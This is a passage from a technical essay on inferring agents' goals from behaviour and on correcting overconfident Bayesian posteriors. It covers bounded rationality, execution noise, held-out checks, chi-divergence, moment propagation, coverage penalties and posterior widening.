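An observer can also model limitations other than discounting. In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) studied agents that plan only a few steps ahead and sometimes act by accident. In one example, an agent that wants a red gem uses its key too early and locks itself out. When the agent opens the first door, an observer that assumes Boltzmann-rational choice shifts towards believing it wants a yellow gem, the only one it can still reach without keys. An observer that models limited planning becomes confident that the agent wants the red gem, as people do.

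Across 16 such sequences, the model's probabilities had a correlation of 0.87 with people's judgements. Alanqary and colleagues chose the model's settings to maximise that correlation and didn't test calibration against the true goals. A richer model of this kind helps the observer only when the agent's mistakes are ones the model includes.

### Slips and intentions

An observer can also separate what an agent did from what it meant to do. Mahadew and Shock (2026), in *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, studied the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. With probability $\varepsilon$, the game flips a player's intended action. If the observer thinks beforehand that the other player intends to cooperate with probability $p$, then after seeing a defection that probability is

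$$\frac{p\,\varepsilon}{p\,\varepsilon + (1-p)(1-\varepsilon)}$$

With $p = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the probability is 50%. An observer who wrongly assumed $\varepsilon = 0.01$ would calculate 8%. Mahadew and Shock give their agent the true value of $\varepsilon$, which observers of real systems may not know.

Over 5,000 rounds against an opponent that copied its last move, one study's agent did better than an agent that took every action as intentional. When two such agents played each other, cooperation collapsed between noise levels of 10% and 15%. One reason is that each agent's retaliation gave the other real evidence of hostility. The study measures cooperation and scores rather than calibration.

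This approach can correct for random slips but not systematic mistakes. The agent in the corridors chooses the coin 82% of the time, and if it intended to take the gem, no slip rate below 50% would produce that result.

### Predicting held-out choices

A common check is to fit the model to some of the agent's choices and predict the rest. This can reveal misspecification only if the held-out choices come from situations where the model's error affects its predictions. The table compares the short-sighted agent's choices with the predictions of the observer who inferred that the gem was worth 3.1. The coin is always one step away.

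| Steps to the gem | Agent takes the gem | Observer's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 29% |
| 2 | 73% | 23% |
| 3 (observed) | 18% | 18% |
| 5 | 3% | 12% |

The observer's predictions are perfect for more choices of the kind already observed, however many the observer checks. With the gem one step away, five choices would almost certainly be enough to reject the model, because the agent would usually take the gem all five times, and the observer gives that a probability of 0.2%. The failed prediction still wouldn't show whether the mistake was in the discount factor, the rationality coefficient or something else.

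Testing the model on held-out choices from a single environment can be completely uninformative. Skalse and Abate (2022) note that if an agent takes every action with positive probability, some reward function makes the Boltzmann-rational model reproduce its behaviour exactly. An observer who allows every reward function will therefore predict held-out choices well given enough data, whatever biases the agent has. Even if the model of the agent is correct, the inferred reward may have the wrong optimal policies in a new environment, as the example of the widened pit showed. Skalse and Abate prove the same for a new discount factor.

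### Agents trained with known goals

The most demanding check is to run the method on trained agents whose goals the observer already knows. This can reveal errors that nobody thought to simulate, because the agents' behaviour comes from training rather than from the observer's model. The spacecraft agents of Hong and colleagues are a small example.

*IR³* (2026) applies the idea to language models trained on a known reward. It reconstructs the reward from the trained model's behaviour, then trains a new model on the reconstruction. The new model achieved 96 to 99% of the original model's improvement on the true reward. The paper includes this retraining step because a reconstructed reward can correlate highly with the true one and still differ in the cases that most affect training. Retraining can expose such differences, but it doesn't measure how confident an observer should be in the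 reconstruction.

A coverage test on trained agents would show whether an observer's uncertainty estimates stay calibrated when its model of the agent is wrong, provided that the observer establishes each agent's actual goal separately from its training reward. The observer must also exclude the situations used to establish the goal from the data used to infer it. Even if the test goes well, the estimates could be miscalibrated for an agent with a limitation that the tested agents didn't have.

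## Correcting a posterior that is too narrow

An observer whose 90% intervals contain the truth only half the time can choose a better approximation, train the network that returns the posterior differently, or widen the posterior afterwards. Most of these remedies correct errors of computation. They don't help if the behaviour fits several goals equally well, because the exact posterior is then uncertain too. Most also don't help if the assumed model of the agent is wrong.

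### Keeping the correlations

The most direct way to correct a mean-field posterior is to allow the unknowns to be correlated. In the coin and gem example, a normal approximation with a free correlation equals the exact posterior, so coverage of the coin weight rises from 51% to 90%.

A drawback of modeling correlations is that their number grows with the square of the number of unknowns. The 64-square gridworlds in which Bajgar and colleagues tested QVIRL have 320 action values and therefore 51,040 pairs. QVIRL avoids storing a correlation for each pair by computing them from its embeddings. Its coverage was far better than AVRIL's, though the correlations may not explain the whole gain.

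QVIRL also learns its uncertainty only in the states it trains on. Bajgar and colleagues recommend adding training states the expert never visited, for example from trial runs of the learned policy, because that is where an observer most needs to know how uncertain the reward is.

### A divergence that penalises omissions

The usual KL divergence lets an approximation ignore a likely goal at little cost. Dieng, Tran and colleagues (2016), in *Variational Inference via χ Upper Bound Minimization*, replace it with the chi-divergence:

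$$D_{\chi^2}(p\,\|\,q) = \mathbb{E}_q\left[\left(\frac{p(\theta \mid \text{behaviour})}{q(\theta)}\right)^2\right] - 1$$

This divergence is infinite if $q$ gives no probability to something that $p$ considers possible. Take the earlier posterior of 49.5% for the coin, 49.5% for the right-hand end and 1% for a third goal. The divergence is infinite if $q$ puts everything on the coin and 0.47 if it gives each goal one third. The even split therefore has the lower divergence here, whereas under KL putting everything on the coin does.

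The algorithm draws samples from $q$, divides the prior times the likelihood by $q$ for each sample, and squares the result. It then adjusts $q$ to reduce the average of these squares. A few samples with huge ratios can dominate that average, which makes the adjustments noisy. Dieng and colleagues describe reducing this noise as an open problem.

The method was tested on the shooting positions of four basketball players, with a long MCMC run as the reference. Its error in the estimated uncertainty was 3 to 11% lower than that of ordinary variational inference for three players and 2% higher for the fourth. The gain is modest, and the test didn't measure coverage.

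A wider posterior can still be too narrow for some quantities. For the coin and gem weights, the best independent normal distribution under the chi-divergence has a variance of 0.75 per weight, compared with the exact variance of 0.52. Its 90% intervals cover each weight 95% of the time, but the sum of the weights only 85% of the time.

### Passing uncertainty between unknowns

Mean-field inference loses the part of each unknown's variance that comes from not knowing the others. The moment propagation method of Ormerod and colleagues puts it back:

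1. Divide the unknowns into blocks and start with a rough distribution for each.
2. For one block, work out the mean and variance it would have if the others were known.
3. Average that variance over the current distributions of the other blocks, and add the variance of the conditional mean.
4. Fit a convenient distribution with the resulting mean and variance, then move to the next block and repeat until nothing changes.

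For the coin weight, the third step is

$$v_{\text{coin}} \leftarrow \tfrac{1}{11} + \left(\tfrac{10}{11}\right)^2 v_{\text{gem}}$$

The mean-field variance is 0.09. Successive updates of the two weights give 0.17 and 0.23, and after about two dozen updates the variances are within 1% of the exact value, 0.52. However, the weights still have separate distributions, so an observer who treats them as independent gets the wrong variance for their sum.

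Another version keeps a joint normal distribution, so it can represent correlations, but a correlation that starts at zero stays at zero. If it started from the mean-field answer in this example, it would leave both variances at 0.09.

Ormerod and colleagues measured how much each unknown's approximate distribution overlapped with the one from a long MCMC run. If the overlap with the exact posterior is 99%, a 90% interval from the approximation must contain between 89 and 91% of the exact posterior probability. On a spam-detection dataset with 58 unknowns, the median overlap was 53% for mean-field inference and 99% for the joint version of moment propagation. The joint version took about 2.3 seconds, including its starting approximation, compared with 40 seconds for a short MCMC run.

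The method's result can depend on its starting point. On a dataset with 86 unknowns, the median overlap was 98% from one starting point but 44% from another, where the worst unknown had an overlap of only 0.5%. Ormerod and colleagues attribute the failure to numerical instability. Comparing results from two starting points would have revealed the failure.

### Penalising poor coverage during training

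A neural posterior estimator can learn to avoid overconfidence if its training objective includes coverage. For each simulated case in a batch, Falkiewicz and colleagues estimate $\alpha$, the share of the posterior probability that has a lower density than the true value. If the posteriors are calibrated, these shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The method sorts the $N$ shares and adds a penalty for uneven spacing, with a weight $\lambda$:

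$$\lambda\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\frac{i}{N} - \alpha_{(i)}\right)^2$$

A conservative version of the method counts only the terms in which $\alpha_{(i)}$ is below $i/N$, which indicate overconfidence. Counting and sorting don't provide useful gradients for training, so the method replaces them with smooth approximations. With this method, training on a GPU takes about twice as long.

Falkiewicz and colleagues tested the penalty on six problems with eight simulation budgets each, using 10,000 test cases per problem. They report coverage only in plots, where many curves lay below the diagonal without the penalty. With the cautious version of the penalty, the networks that estimate the ratio of posterior to prior were overconfident on only one problem, and only at the smallest budget. The networks that return a posterior directly remained overconfident on the gravitational-wave problem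 at every budget. Falkiewicz and colleagues expect a larger $\lambda$ to fix both failures.

Aiming for exact calibration worked less well. The coverage curves often became S-shaped because the posteriors were overconfident at low levels and underconfident at high ones. These errors roughly cancelled when averaged, so a single summary number would have made the posteriors look calibrated.

### Averaging many networks

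When simulations are scarce, many networks fit the training cases equally well but disagree about new ones. Choosing one network hides that disagreement. A Bayesian neural network instead has a probability distribution over its weights, and it averages the outputs of networks drawn from that distribution.

The choice of prior over a Bayesian neural network's weights strongly affects calibration. In *Low-Budget Simulation-Based Inference with Bayesian Neural Networks*, Delaunoy, de la Brassinne Bonardeaux and colleagues (2024) found that the usual normal priors gave miscalibrated posteriors before the network had seen any data. They tuned the weight prior so that the average posterior before training is the prior over the unknown quantity, which has perfect coverage. Training then moves the posterior away from that prior as evidence accumulates.

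On the test problems, the resulting posteriors were underconfident on average even with about ten simulations, while single networks were overconfident. The method needed more simulations than ordinary networks to give the true value the same density. Each answer also requires running every sampled network, so 100 samples take 100 times as long as one.

Delaunoy and colleagues then tried a cosmology problem in which each simulation takes roughly 800 processor-hours, which is closer to training an agent than to running a planner. They had to reduce the weight of the prior to a hundredth of its normal value to get useful predictions. A few hundred simulations were then enough for informative posteriors with good coverage. But the same change made some posteriors overconfident on the other problems. With 200 test cases, a measured coverage of 90% also has a standard error of about 2 percentage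 points.

### Widening by a factor from simulated agents

An observer can also keep the approximation and correct its width. Cai, Greengard and colleagues (2026), in *Approximate posterior recalibration*, use the same simulations as simulation-based calibration checking. For each simulated case, they compute how many reported standard deviations separate the true value from the posterior mean:

$$z = \frac{\theta_{\text{true}} - \mu}{\sigma}$$

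To check the widths of its posteriors, an observer can divide each error (the true value minus the posterior mean) by the posterior standard deviation. If the widths are right, the resulting scores have a standard deviation of 1. If it is 2, the errors are typically twice as large as reported, so the observer doubles the distance of every posterior draw from the posterior mean. Another method tries many scaling factors and keeps the one that gives the desired coverage at a chosen level, such as 90% intervals that contain the true value 90% of the time.

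For the coin weight, the mean-field standard deviation is 0.30, but the true weights of simulated agents vary around the posterior mean with a standard deviation of 0.72. The scores therefore have a standard deviation of 2.40. Multiplying the posterior's width by 2.40 extends the 90% interval from 0.50 to 1.19 on either side of the mean and raises its coverage from 51% to 90%. With 100 simulated agents, the estimated factor has a standard error of 0.17, so coverage would typically be between 87% and 92%. With 1,000 agents, it would typically be between 89% and 91%.

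Cai and colleagues tested the procedure on a normal posterior that they had deliberately made three times too narrow. Its 90% intervals would cover 42%. The estimated factor was 3.08, and coverage rose to 90.9%. They also applied it to a variational posterior for the average effect of a coaching programme in eight schools. The factor was 2.48, which implies a coverage of about 49% beforehand if the errors were normal, and coverage afterwards was again 90.9%. (For the alternative method, they print 98.7% coverage for the 90% interval. This must be a misprint, because the 95% interval with the same factor covers only 94.9%.)

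The variational posteriors in the schools example were only about half as wide as the MCMC posteriors, so widening them by a factor of 2 would have corrected the width. The widening beyond that compensates for misplaced posterior means.

The correction requires as many runs of the fast method as the check itself, and these runs can take longer than running MCMC on a single agent. Widening the posterior therefore saves computing time only if the observer has more than a few agents to judge.

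Cai and colleagues show that drawing the simulated cases from the real agent's posterior makes even an exact posterior inaccurate, although it would focus the correction on plausible goals. In their example, the correction changes the exact posterior's mean from 0.5 to 0.75 and its standard deviation from 0.71 to 0.61. A 90% interval from the corrected posterior would then contain 82% of the exact posterior's probability. They think the approach may still work for models with many similar groups.

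### Rescaling with labelled cases

For answers that come with a single confidence $p$, the observer can use cases with known answers to learn how to convert confidence into a probability. Three methods are common:

- **Temperature scaling** divides the log-odds by a number $T$. With $T=2$, a confidence of 99% becomes 91% and 80% becomes 67%.
- **Platt scaling** also adds a constant, so that $\text{logit}(p') = a\,\text{logit}(p) + b$.
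- **Isotonic scaling** fits any curve that never decreases, usually a series of steps.

In the earlier example of ten CoinRun agents, the overconfident observer gave each of four agents an 80% probability of pursuing the right-hand end, but only one did. Temperature scaling can't correct this, because no positive $T$ moves a probability from above 50% to below it. Platt scaling can move it below 50%, and isotonic scaling would map 80% to 25%. But more flexible methods need more labelled cases, and this 25% is based on only four agents, so its standard error is 22 points.

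Labelled real cases can also correct errors in the simulator, which simulated cases can't reveal. *Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification* (2025) uses such real cases to correct a whole posterior. With 1,000 labelled cases on a simple normal problem, the corrected posteriors had nearly flat rank histograms, unlike those of a network trained only on simulations. To apply this method to trained agents, an observer would need a comparable collection of agents with known goals.

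### What no correction restores

Rescaling a confidence doesn't add information. Temperature and Platt scaling keep the answers in the same order, provided $a$ is positive, and isotonic scaling can change the order only by creating ties between neighbouring answers. If an observer gives every agent the same probability, all three methods will also give every agent the same probability. When the posterior covers a list of goals, temperature scaling also leaves any goal with zero probability at zero.

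Widening can't recover a missing peak either. Suppose the exact posterior has two equal peaks ten standard deviations apart, and the approximation covers only one. To reach 90% coverage, the observer would have to make its interval 6.6 times as wide. The new interval would be more than three times as long as the two intervals in the exact 90% region combined, and would consist mostly of values that the evidence rules out.

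A single factor also can't correct errors in opposite directions. The next table shows several remedies applied to the coin and gem weights after one measurement. The last column is the expected information gain, which is the average increase in the log-density of the true weights relative to the prior.

| Posterior | Coverage of coin weight | Coverage of sum | Coverage of difference | Information gain |
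|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Mean-field | 51% | 38% | 98% | −2.36 |
| Mean-field, widened 2.40 times | 90% | 77% | over 99.9% | 0.65 |
| Independent, chi-divergence | 95% | 85% | over 99.9% | 0.59 |
| Normal with correlation | 90% | 90% | 90% | 1.52 |

The correct factor is 2.40 for each weight, 3.32 for their sum and 0.72 for their difference. The observer can estimate a separate factor for each quantity of interest, but as Cai and colleagues point out, this doesn't produce a corrected joint posterior. *Simulation-based population inference of LISA's Galactic binaries* (2025) instead calibrates the highest-density regions of a ten-dimensional posterior as a whole. If the region labelled 80% contains the truth in only 60% of simulated cases, for example, the observer can relabel it as a 60% region. This corrects the label but doesn't move the region, which may still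 be in the wrong place.

A correction may also fail on agents that differ from those it was learned from. If the coin and gem weights of real agents vary twice as much as the prior assumes, the widened interval covers the coin weight 60% of the time instead of 90%. A widening factor learned from agents observed once gives 42% coverage for agents observed ten times, because the mean-field error grows with the data. One of the activation oracles had the same transfer problem with new secret words.

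### The price of caution

No correction is exact, so an observer may want intervals that are slightly too wide, as Delaunoy recommends. In tests of the coverage penalty, however, a stronger penalty lowered the posterior density at the true value, and Falkiewicz and colleagues recommend the weakest penalty that removes overconfidence on average.

How much information the observer loses by widening a posterior depends on whether the posterior has the right shape. If the observer widens the correlated posterior in the table by 20% in every direction, coverage rises to 95% and the information gain falls only from 1.52 to 1.46. Doubling the width instead reduces the gain to 0.89. The widened mean-field posterior has a gain of only 0.65, although its coverage of each weight is exactly 90%, because it has lost the correlation. A small safety margin therefore loses little information, but the observer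 should correct the shape before adding one.
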